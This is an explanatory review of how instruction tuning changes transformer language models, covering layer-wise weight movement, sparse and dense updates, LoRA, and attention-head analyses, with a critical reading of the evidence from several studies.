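# Where in a transformer instruction tuning concentrates its changes

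## What instruction tuning changes, and three ways to say where

Developers first train a large language model on a huge corpus to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The result is called a base model. If you give a base model the line "Name a river in France.", it may well continue with "Name a river in Spain.", because lines like that often come in lists. Instruction tuning trains the model further so that it replies "The Loire." instead. Developers collect pairs of requests and good responses, then adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the good responses likely. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

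Researchers compare models before and after instruction tuning to find which parts of the network account for the difference. Almost all the evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 32 billion parameters.

### One request through the model

The models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. To process the request about the French river, the model splits it into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to the model table in *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026). A token's vector between two layers is called its hidden state. Each layer computes something from the hidden states and adds the result back in, so a hidden state is a running sum of what earlier layers contributed.

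A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward block. The attention part moves information between tokens, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at token $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q \,(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

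where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the current token's hidden state into a query, and $W_K$ turns that of each token so far into a key. A query and a key that match well give a large attention weight $a_{ij}$. The value matrix $W_V$ then extracts what the head will carry over, and the output matrix $W_O$ puts it in a form the head can add to the current hidden state.

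At the full stop that ends the request, where the reply has to begin, one attention head might put most of its weight on "France" and bring over information about the country. Another might put its weight on "Name", which marks the sentence as a command. Real heads seldom have such clear-cut roles. A head's queries and keys determine where it gets information from, while its values and outputs determine what information it brings over. Tuning could in principle change either one without the other.

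The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, works on each token separately. It computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ acts as a pattern detector. The strength of the match is one neuron's activation, and it scales a row of $W_{\text{out}}$ that the block adds to the hidden state. A neuron that responds to "river" together with "France" could add a vector that makes "Loire" more likely. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

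Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because layers add to the hidden state, whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. They also note that different heads can write into separate subspaces, sets of directions in the hidden state that do not interact. So the effect of a change can reach much later layers, or it can end up in a direction that nothing later uses.

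### Base and tuned pairs

Given $k$ pairs of a request $q_i$ and a response $y_i$, instruction tuning looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q_i)$$

which is, up to notation, how Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, state the objective. The loss covers only the tokens of the response, as *Position* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in testing base models, spells out. Otherwise this is the same next-token training as before, on different text.

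Instruction tuning normally doesn't change the architecture, so every matrix in the tuned model has a counterpart of the same shape in the base model. A researcher can therefore subtract one matrix from the other, run both models on the same sentence and compare the results, or move a layer from one model to the other.

Many released "instruct" or "chat" models have gone through preference tuning as well as instruction tuning. This later stage trains on judgements of which of two responses is better, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 Instruct models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers. Subtracting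 the base weights from either of these models' final weights gives the combined change from all the stages, so a study that attributes the whole difference to instruction tuning may be describing the effects of DPO.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, looked through the common open model families for those with both a base model and a version tuned only with SFT, and settled on OLMo 2 and Mistral 7B. Their survey lists the final OLMo 2 Instruct model as pure SFT, which the OLMo 2 report contradicts, but the error doesn't affect their experiments because those used the separate SFT checkpoints. For Mistral, the evidence that the instruct model is SFT-only comes from *Mistral 7B* (2023), which presents it as a quick demonstration made by fine-tuning the base model on public instruction datasets.

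The better remedy is for developers to release a checkpoint from every training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such series for several sizes of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and for Tülu 3 and Zephyr. Comparing base with SFT, and then SFT with DPO, shows which changes each stage made.

The base model in the pair may also have been trained on instruction data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) say in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instruction data late in base training to prepare for post-training. *From Geometry to Behavior* lists the Qwen 2.5 base models as having had instruction data in pretraining, and the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 base models as trained on next-token prediction alone. If a base model already partly follows instructions, a small difference between it and its tuned version may only mean that much of the change happened during base training.

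### Three meanings of "where"

Even with a clean pair of base and tuned models, the question "where did tuning change the model?" is ambiguous. It can refer to how far the weights moved, how differently the two models compute, or which changes the new behaviour depends on. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from papers that measure one of these but word their conclusions as if they had measured another.

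Weight movement is the easiest to measure. For each layer, it is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the tuned and base weights. Zhao and colleagues compute it for the four attention matrices of each layer. The calculation requires no input text, and it shows how far training moved a layer's weights but not what effect the change had.

A difference in computation shows up only when both models process the same text. Researchers compare the hidden states after each layer using a similarity score, commonly centered kernel alignment (CKA), and the result depends on both the text and the score. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) finds that hidden states before and after supervised fine-tuning point in almost the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity. But the features diverge significantly when he decomposes the same states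 with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features. Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, a difference visible at layer 20 may also originate in an earlier layer, such as layer 3.

Testing for dependence requires an intervention. The researcher restores the base weights in one layer, copies an internal activation from one run into another (activation patching), or sets some components to zero (pruning), then checks whether the model still follows the request.

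A made-up model with ten layers shows how far the answers can come apart. Suppose one entry of its hidden state, $s$, stands for "this is a request", and another, $r$, for "reply now". The model replies if $r$ is above 0.5 at the end. Layers 2 to 6 each add $2s$ to $r$. In the base model layer 1 leaves $s$ at zero, so $r$ stays at zero and the model just continues the text. Tuning makes two changes:

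- It shifts a weight in layer 1 by 0.1, which sets $s$ to 0.1.
- It shifts a weight in layer 10 by 5, but that weight multiplies an entry that is zero for every request anyone tries.

The tuned model replies because five additions of 0.2 bring $r$ to 1. Weight movement places the change in layer 10, by a factor of fifty. Computation places it in layers 2 to 6, whose outputs differ most between the two models even though tuning did not change those layers. Dependence on the change places it in layer 1, because restoring the old weight there stops the replies, while restoring layer 10 does not.

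The toy model also shows how deletion tests can mislead. Removing any three of layers 2 to 6 means $r$ reaches only 0.4, so the replies stop again. Deletion therefore finds parts that the behaviour uses, but the base model may already have had them. Only a swap between base and tuned versions tests whether the behaviour depends on the change made by tuning.

Real models show a milder version of the same split. Zhao and colleagues find the largest weight updates and the sharpest drop in hidden-state similarity near the top of the stack, but when they train only some layers, the middle ones give the best results. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) likewise finds that weight changes in the middle layers correlate most strongly with improvement after tuning. A correlation across models is weaker evidence than an intervention, but it still shows that the layers that change most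 need not be the ones whose changes are associated with better results.

### Whether small means superficial

People ask where tuning acts for both practical and theoretical reasons. If only some layers matter, developers can train those and leave the rest alone, which takes less compute and may preserve the model's existing knowledge. The theoretical reason is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed by Chunting Zhou and colleagues in 2023, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with users. Their evidence was that about 1,000 well-chosen examples turn a base model into a good instruction follower. If tuning mostly teaches style and format, its changes might be small or close to the output, where the model's computations become words.

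Hewitt and colleagues pushed the idea about as far as it goes. They first trained Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on the responses alone, with the requests removed. An automatic judge preferred its answers to those of a normally tuned Llama-2-7B 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality and the base model managed 2.4%. Training only on poems, with the poem's title as the request, gave 22.9%, and the model did not answer everything in verse. (Training on chess games gave 2.1%, so not just any data will do.)

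Then they replaced training with three handwritten rules. At each step, the method multiplies the base model's probability for every next token by a probability from the rules, then rescales. One rule makes ending the response steadily more likely as it gets longer. Another penalises tokens already used in the response. The last shifts the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts, for example lowering those of "I" and "should" and raising those of a line break and an exclamation mark. With these rules the base model won 24.4% of the comparisons, and removing any one of them cut the figure to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

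Part of the explanation is that the base model can already match requests to responses. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the right response to a request than to a good response to some other request. The base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the tuned one 77.4%. The base model doesn't answer because it assigns even higher probability to continuations that aren't responses.

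This is good evidence that a crude adjustment after the last layer can produce some instruction following, but poor evidence about what tuning does inside the network. The answers are often weak, and the authors consider only one of the paper's three examples really good. In his web summary, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt asks whether models learn these rules when they train on a single task, and answers "Probably not."

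A small change in the output is not necessarily a simple one. Hewitt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good response anyway. They compare this to chess, where a weak engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which of the other moves to change, and to what, could still be very hard. The effect of tuning also depends on the training data. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT on good enough demonstrations may add behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself, rather than only bring out what was already there.

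In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to make "small" precise by measuring the length of the shortest program they can find that, with access to a model's weights, reaches a given score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes is enough for strong performance, which favours the hypothesis. But reaching the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this account, the knowledge can come from pretraining while tuning makes it much more usable. Program length also doesn't show where in the model the changes are, since an adapter of a few kilobytes can sit in one layer or be spread across all of them.

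## How far the weights of each layer and block move

Researchers usually measure weight movement with the Frobenius norm of the difference between the tuned and base weights:

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(W^{\text{tuned}}_{ij}-W^{\text{base}}_{ij}\right)^2}$$

For a whole layer, the sum runs over all its matrices. Which layers "changed most" can depend on what you divide the result by.

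### What counts as a large change

Suppose the weights of an early layer have a norm of 50 and tuning moves them by 0.05, while the weights of a late layer have a norm of 200 and move by 0.10. The late layer moved twice as far, but relative to their starting norms, the early layer changed twice as much (0.1% versus 0.05%). There is a decent case for the relative measure, because doubling every weight in a matrix doubles its output, so a change of a given size distorts the output proportionally less when the weights are larger.

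The numbers in this example are plausible. Zhao and colleagues report a J-shaped curve for OLMo 2 13B that climbs from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. Their measure is an absolute norm over the attention matrices alone, so the curve doesn't show whether the last layers also changed most in relative terms, or whether the feed-forward blocks follow the same pattern.

The norm of a block's change also depends on how many weights the block has. In LLaMA-7B, Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the attention part of a layer has four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 67 million weights. The feed-forward block has three matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, or about 135 million. If tuning changed every weight by the same amount, the norm of the feed-forward block's change would be $\sqrt{135/67} \approx 1.4$ times larger, and the block would account for two thirds of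 the squared change. These differences would come entirely from the block's size, so they wouldn't show that tuning concentrates on feed-forward blocks. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of weights removes this effect and gives the root-mean-square change per weight.

In *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of models tuned for medicine, the feed-forward blocks hold 87.8% of the squared change in one set of 196 matrices, but they also hold 87.4% of the weights. Per weight, they moved about 2% more than the attention matrices. In another model, the feed-forward blocks again hold a large share of the squared change, but the attention matrices stand out most clearly in relative change. The paper treats the feed-forward share as a reason to run interventions on those blocks, and explicitly not as evidence that they alone carry the new behaviour.

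### A thousand tuned models

Public base and instruct models are also hard to compare because they differ in data, training length and learning rate all at once. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* by tuning 12 base models themselves on 10 English datasets. The models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and were developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese. Three of the datasets contain general requests, two code, and two mathematics. The other three come from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions.

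A standard run trained ten times over on 1,000 examples from one dataset. The team did this once with all weights trainable and once with LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains small add-on matrices. Including further runs on mixed and larger datasets, there were 1,070 runs, of which 1,059 finished. Most of the results cover ten base models because evaluation problems ruled out two others.

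For each relative depth, Harada and colleagues then measured how far the weights moved and how well this movement correlated with the gain in benchmark accuracy. The raw weight change grows toward the output, much as in the J-shaped curve. But the correlation peaks at a relative depth of about 0.6, which would be around layer 19 in a 32-layer model. At that depth, larger changes go with larger gains in every base model they tested.

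The choice of norm is less of a worry for this second result. Harada and colleagues don't define their measure of weight change, so the upward slope of the raw curve could look different in relative terms. But all runs from the same base model start from identical weights. Dividing a layer's change by its starting norm, or by the square root of its size, would divide every run's value by the same constant, and that leaves a correlation within one base model exactly where it was. (Pooling several base models is another matter, since the constants then differ.)

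Two other results point to the same depth. First, the patterns of weight change in different base models agree best in the middle layers. Individual weights in a Qwen model don't correspond to individual weights in a Mistral model, so the comparison presumably concerns how much each layer moves under each of the ten datasets. Second, Harada and colleagues ran 9,974 training requests through the models, took the hidden state of each request's last token after every layer, and estimated the intrinsic dimensionality of these states, which is roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe where they lie. Base and tuned models hardly differ in the lower half of the stack, but from about 0.6 of the way up through to the output, the tuned models have clearly higher dimensionality. All of the ten base models except Yi 1.5 9B show this increase.

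Harada and colleagues conclude that the largest edits are not the most consequential ones and that mid-layer updates expand the space the model uses. The correlation between mid-layer change and scores doesn't establish this, because they never changed the middle layers alone. Anything that both moves those layers and raises scores would produce the same correlation, and the training data are an obvious candidate. Alpaca and UltraChat raised scores on most tasks and the FLAN sets lowered them, but these datasets differ in many ways, including length. The FLAN knowledge examples average about 22 words and the UltraChat ones nearly 400. If the more useful datasets also push the middle layers further, the correlation would appear even if the improvement came from layer 3. The rise in dimensionality may also originate in earlier layers.

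The average accuracy also mostly measures abilities other than instruction following. Of the 12 benchmarks, two (MT-Bench and AlpacaEval) test how well a model responds to open-ended requests. The other ten test mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and exam questions, and three of these are English, Chinese and Japanese versions of the same kind of multiple-choice exam. Instruction following probably still affects those ten scores somewhat, since the models had to answer without worked examples and a model that rambles on after the question will lose marks. But the peak at 0.6 is for average accuracy, and the peak for instruction following alone could be elsewhere.

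### Attention against feed-forward blocks

Other recent measurements break the change down by type of matrix, and they differ on whether one type consistently changes most. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models before and after training for step-by-step reasoning. The attention output matrix $W_O$ moved furthest in the 14B and 32B models and second furthest in the 1.5B models. By contrast, *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) finds that no type of matrix consistently dominates after on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades every token. The prominence of $W_O$ may therefore be specific to one kind of post-training.

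*LsrIF* (2026) is more relevant here because it trains models to follow instructions with a logical structure. It finds that, in relative terms, the attention value and output matrices and the feed-forward block change more in the lower layers. In the upper layers, the key matrix changes more and the value matrix changes less. The amount of change varies more from layer to layer in the attention matrices than in the feed-forward ones. The paper suggests that the change in the keys may reflect the upper layers adapting how the model matches tokens to each other, but this is a guess based only on the weights.

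The number format used to store the weights can also determine how the change is divided among blocks. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) applies LoRA to a model in which many layers use Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention. With the weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the input matrices of the Mamba layers account for 52% of the squared change, the shared experts (feed-forward blocks that process every token) for 43%, and attention for 6%. More than half of the total squared change is in the last third of the model.

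The same paper also examines a version of the model in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. In this version, the shared experts do not change at all, because the format has so few possible values that updates of this size round back to the old ones. The Mamba input matrices' share rises to 78%. This version also improved less, which the paper attributes to where in the model the format allows changes. A researcher who had only the 4-bit model would report that tuning does not change the shared experts.

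The safest general statement for now is that feed-forward blocks tend to account for most of the squared change because they contain most of the weights. Attention matrices can change more relative to their starting size.

### Dense and sparse updates

A norm also doesn't show how many weights changed. Changing 10,000 weights by 0.001 each gives the same norm as changing one weight by 0.1. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted the unchanged weights and found only about 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 68.5–96% after reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO).

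Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a similar fraction of the weights in nearly every matrix of every layer. Only the normalisation weights, which rescale hidden states, hardly changed. The updates were also close to full rank, at over 99% of the maximum for four models, so they were not confined to a few directions in each matrix.

Their explanation is that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it might have written itself. Reinforcement learning usually trains on the model's own answers, while supervised data typically come from elsewhere. Four of their comparisons separate the method from the data:

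| Model | Training | Data close to the model's own output | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own filtered answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | SFT | no | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-DPO | DPO after SFT | yes | 81.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | no | 7.7% |

The split corresponds to differences in the data rather than the algorithm. But many of these are public checkpoints from different developers, who may also have used different learning rates, and later work suggests that the learning rate matters a great deal.

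Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In bfloat16, however, the gap between neighbouring values depends on the size of the weight. Around 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so any change that bfloat16 can represent exceeds the tolerance. Around 0.001 it is about 0.000008, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, call the fixed tolerance unreliable for this reason and use one that scales with the weight. They find that 0.6–18.8% of weights are unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, compared with about 36–92% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged, though some of its updates change many more weights than the earlier figures suggested.

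Many of the weights that appear unchanged did receive updates. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. Training software commonly keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight and rounds it to bfloat16 when the model runs. To show up after rounding, an update has to exceed roughly $|w|/256$, where $w$ is the weight, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical step moves a weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in their experiments, so it would take some 26 steps in the same direction before the change became visible.

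*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) directly compares number formats for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. After an optimizer step in one reinforcement-learning run, only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights were unchanged. When the weights were rounded to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16, 97.6% appeared unchanged, and the share was even higher in bfloat16. This paper and Miahi and Belilovsky measure single steps, while Mukherjee and colleagues compare the start and end of a whole training run, so the percentages aren't interchangeable. But Zhu and colleagues tested the rounding explanation on longer runs by raising the learning rate, and the apparent sparsity largely disappeared.

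The updates hidden by rounding also matter. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) finds that models learn more slowly in bfloat16 than in FP16 at the low learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, and attributes this to weights that stay at their old values after rounding. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the average, closes the gap. This fits poorly with the view that training works through a small subnetwork while the other weights play no part.

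Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of layer 13, on average 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, against 43% expected by chance. They attribute the overlap to the pretrained model biasing where updates go. Some of it may instead arise because small weights cross a rounding boundary more easily in every run, since the chance baseline doesn't account for weight size. Two runs can also change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares pairs of models trained with reinforcement learning and finds that their updates to the same layer are nearly orthogonal.

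So supervised updates are dense, at least when the data come from outside the model, and much of the sparsity of reinforcement learning comes from updates too small for the number format to register. Neither finding shows changes concentrated in particular layers. In *Sparsity Curse*, too, the intermediate layers of the 7B models change by roughly the same amount at every depth. The counts are most useful for judging public instruct models that went through several training stages. In the Llama 3.1 8B rows of the table, SFT changed over 90% of the weights and DPO under 20%, so by count most of the difference from the base model comes from SFT.

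### Learning rates, gradients and LoRA

How far each layer's weights move depends partly on the optimizer. Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each weight's recent average gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients usually are. Miahi and Belilovsky note that in stable training this makes a typical step about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A layer whose gradients are ten times smaller can therefore move just as far. The common assumption that layers with large gradients move furthest would follow directly from plain gradient descent, but it doesn't follow from Adam. Zhao and colleagues rely on this assumption when they suggest that their curve may rise toward the output because the training signal is strongest there and weakens on its way back through the stack.

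Under Adam, how far a weight moves depends on whether successive steps agree. Over 300 steps of 0.00001 each, a weight moves by 0.003 if all the steps point the same way. If their signs are random, it typically ends up about 0.00017 from where it started, or 17 times less. A layer near the output could move further because its gradients are more consistent, which their average size would not show.

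*GradES* (2025) reads too much into gradient sizes. It reports that the feed-forward matrices of a 0.6B Qwen model had larger gradient norms than the attention matrices throughout tuning, and infers that they need more steps to converge. But as with the LLaMA-7B weight changes, matrix size affects the comparison, because this norm adds up the absolute values of all entries. A matrix with more entries therefore gets a higher value even if its typical gradient is no larger.

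The learning rate can change the shape of the profile as well as its scale, even though the rate is normally the same for every layer, because stored weights are rounded. Large weights need larger updates before their stored values change, so the parts of a model with large weights can look frozen at a low learning rate and begin to move as the rate goes up. Reinforcement learning tends to use lower rates than supervised fine-tuning (in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable), which is another reason not to attribute differences between their profiles to the training objective alone.

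LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the profile by design. It freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, so that the tuned model uses

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale, $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. With $r = 16$, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change can have a rank of at most 16, whereas ordinary tuning produces changes of much higher rank (in the medical audit, an average effective rank of about 478 for attention matrices and 1,522 for feed-forward ones). And if the developer attaches LoRA only to attention matrices, the feed-forward share of the change is zero because nothing else was possible.

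Harada and colleagues compared LoRA with full tuning by the models' outputs rather than layer by layer. They recorded how much probability each of 757 tuned models assigned to the text of 1,950 benchmark questions, then projected the results onto a two-dimensional map. On the map, LoRA and fully tuned models nearly coincide, with the LoRA models slightly further out. Full tuning did better on reasoning-heavy mathematics benchmarks, while LoRA did slightly better on average on open-ended questions.

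This is useful for someone choosing a method, but it is weaker evidence that LoRA and full tuning make the same internal change. The map separates models almost entirely by family, so two versions of Mistral will be close together even if their internal changes differ. The LoRA runs also used a fifth of the learning rate and four times the batch size, which meant about 80 steps on 1,000 examples, compared with over 300 for full tuning. Harada and colleagues chose these settings after preliminary tests, but because the settings differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low rank.

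*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trains only a subset of a LoRA adapter's parameters in Qwen 2.5 models, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, and compares well-chosen subsets with random ones. Training the random subsets produces a similar overall weight change but barely alters the models' next-token predictions, so two updates of about the same norm can have very different effects. The paper also computes a provisional prediction after each layer by applying the output matrix to the hidden state there. Most of the parameters in the well-chosen subsets are in the lower layers, but the predictions differ most from the base model's in the later ones.

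One remedy is to weight each change by how much the model responds to it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, first define a score $F$ for how closely a hidden state matches the direction associated with following an instruction. They then estimate the contribution of a component $c$, such as one head or neuron, as

$$\sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p \,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_p}$$

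where $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change in weight $p$ and the derivative says how strongly $F$ in the base model responds to that weight. They also divide by the total gap in $F$ between the two models, so that the result is a fraction of the difference. A huge change to a weight that $F$ ignores therefore counts for nothing. The estimate assumes that the response is roughly linear over the distance the weights moved, so Sun and colleagues use it to screen candidates and then check the best ones by copying the tuned weights into the base model.

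## Attention to instruction words, and what feed-forward blocks encode

The size of a weight change doesn't show what the changed weights do. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2023), Wu, Yao and colleagues tried to describe the changes in words by asking which prompt words a model relies on, which pairs of words an attention head connects, and which concepts a feed-forward block stores. Researchers still cite the results as evidence that instruction tuning does more than change format, for example in *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026).

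The study compares LLaMA with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, all at 7 billion parameters. Vicuna is LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users shared. The requests came from three test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 300 from LIMA and 80 from MT-Bench. Each model wrote up to 300 tokens per request, always choosing the most probable next token.

### How much a prompt word matters to the response

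Wu and colleagues define the importance of a prompt token $x_n$ to a response token $y_m$ as the drop in probability when $x_n$ is removed:

$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_{m,/n})$$

Here $Z_m$ is the prompt plus the response so far, and $Z_{m,/n}$ is the same text without $x_n$. Suppose a model gives "Loire" a probability of 0.30 after "Name a river in France." and 0.02 without the word "France". The importance of "France" to "Loire" is then 0.28.

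In practice they didn't remove any words. They estimated the drop from a gradient:

$$I_{n,m} \approx \frac{\partial p(y_m \mid Z_m)}{\partial e_n} \cdot e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the token's input embedding, the vector the model looks up for it. The gradient shows how the probability responds to a tiny change in the embedding, and the formula extrapolates from this to an embedding of all zeros. But a blanked word still takes up a position in the text, unlike a deleted one, and going all the way to zero is not a tiny change. The paper derives the formula without reporting how closely it matches real deletions.

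The gradient shortcut may not even have saved time. A single forward pass with one word removed gives the new probabilities of all the response tokens, so a prompt of 50 tokens needs about 50 passes. The gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each response token, so a response of 300 tokens would need 300.

Models tend to predict common words with more confidence than rare ones, which makes raw importance hard to compare across response tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore divide each importance value by the largest one for the same response token, multiply by 10 and round up. They then set all scores of 7 or below to zero, so a prompt word keeps a score for a response token only if its importance is more than 70% of the highest for that token.

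Importance density combines a prompt token's scores $S_{n,m}$ over the whole response:

$$a_n = \frac{\sum_m S_{n,m}}{\left(\sum_m S_{n,m}^4\right)^{1/4}}$$

A word that scores 10 for one response token and 0 for the rest has a density of 1, while a word that scores 10 for 16 tokens has a density of 160/20 = 8. A high density means the word influences many parts of the response. According to the paper, if two words have the same total, the one with the higher maximum has the higher density, but under this formula it has the lower density. Since the cut-off leaves only scores of 8, 9 and 10, density is close to the number of response tokens the word strongly affects, raised to the power 3/4.

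Wu and colleagues marked the instruction sentences in each prompt by hand and judged whether each response followed them. These are the average densities of the instruction words, after a further normalisation across prompts:

| Test set | LLaMA, all responses | Vicuna, all responses | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
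| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 0.93 |

Density is higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA on every test set, and within Vicuna it is higher for responses that followed the instruction. The gap between the models is clearest on LIMA. On MT-Bench it has a p-value of 0.038, which would not be significant after correcting for three tests. Density varies a lot between responses, with standard deviations of around 0.5, so the two models' distributions overlap heavily.

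It is less clear that tuning changed how the model uses instruction words. The two models wrote different responses, and density depends on the response. LLaMA's averages on Self-Instruct and LIMA are close to Vicuna's for responses that did not follow the instruction. If LLaMA gives useful answers less often, its average would be lower even if both models relied on the instruction equally when they did give one. Scoring both models on the same response would separate these explanations. Longer responses also give a prompt word more chances to score, and the paper doesn't specify whether its normalisation corrects for this.

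The standard for "followed" was also low. A response failed only if it was random or repeated itself, while one with useful but badly organised information passed. So the last two columns mostly compare relevant text with junk. That is a reasonable check on the measure, but it doesn't show that density can distinguish a response that obeys every part of a request from one that ignores half of it.

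Two examples in the paper show how density can mislead. In the first, Vicuna rewrote a wordy sentence fairly well, yet only the first three instruction tokens, "The sentence you", showed a lasting influence, and "Rewrite" did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that a tuned model may only appear to follow an instruction, but the gradient estimate may equally have missed the influence of "Rewrite". In the second, Vicuna kept restating a question about automation and jobs instead of answering it. The instruction words appeared to guide the response throughout because the model was copying them.

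### Reading attention heads as word pairs

Wu and colleagues interpreted attention heads using the weights alone. An attention head in LLaMA-7B turns a hidden state into a query and a key of 128 numbers each. For each position, they found the 100 words whose input embeddings give the largest query value and the 100 that give the largest key value. They paired words from the two lists and kept only the pairs that are unusually similar in GloVe, an older set of word vectors built from how often words occur together. They described each head by the pairs that came up most often across the 128 positions.

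In the last layer of Vicuna, these pairs include "api" with "github", "crime" with "investigate", and many first names with other first names. The paper acknowledges that the pairs for a single head don't form a clear concept.

For each head, they then compared the top 100 pairs before and after tuning. The lists differ more in later layers, and heads in the last layer keep roughly 60–74% of their pairs. This fits the absolute weight changes in other models, which also tend to grow toward the output. The comparison alone doesn't show that the changes are related to instructions.

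Wu and colleagues compared 45 instruction verbs, such as "write", "create" and "classify", with 3,000 common verbs. For each verb, they calculated the percentage of heads that had gained pairs with that verb, counting only heads where the number of such pairs had changed. If the number of pairs with "write" changed in 30 heads and rose in 20 of them, the figure for "write" would be 67%. A figure of 50% means no overall shift.

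| Layers | Vicuna: instruction verbs | Vicuna: common verbs | p | Mistral-Instruct: instruction verbs | Mistral-Instruct: common verbs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 66.0% | 49.6% | 0.005 | 68.9% | 52.7% | 0.011 |
| 9–16 | 62.3% | 50.7% | 0.133 | 55.6% | 51.8% | 0.670 |
| 17–24 | 52.2% | 50.9% | 0.879 | 66.9% | 53.0% | 0.064 |
| 25–32 | 43.5% | 48.7% | 0.486 | 57.0% | 52.1% | 0.570 |

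Pairs change most in the late layers, but the gain for instruction verbs is significant only in layers 1 to 8. Common verbs, the control, stay near 50%, which rules out a general increase in pairs with verbs. A strict correction for eight tests requires a p-value below about 0.006, and only the LLaMA result meets that threshold. The Mistral result for the same layers narrowly misses it, but a similar gap in a second model family makes chance a less likely explanation.

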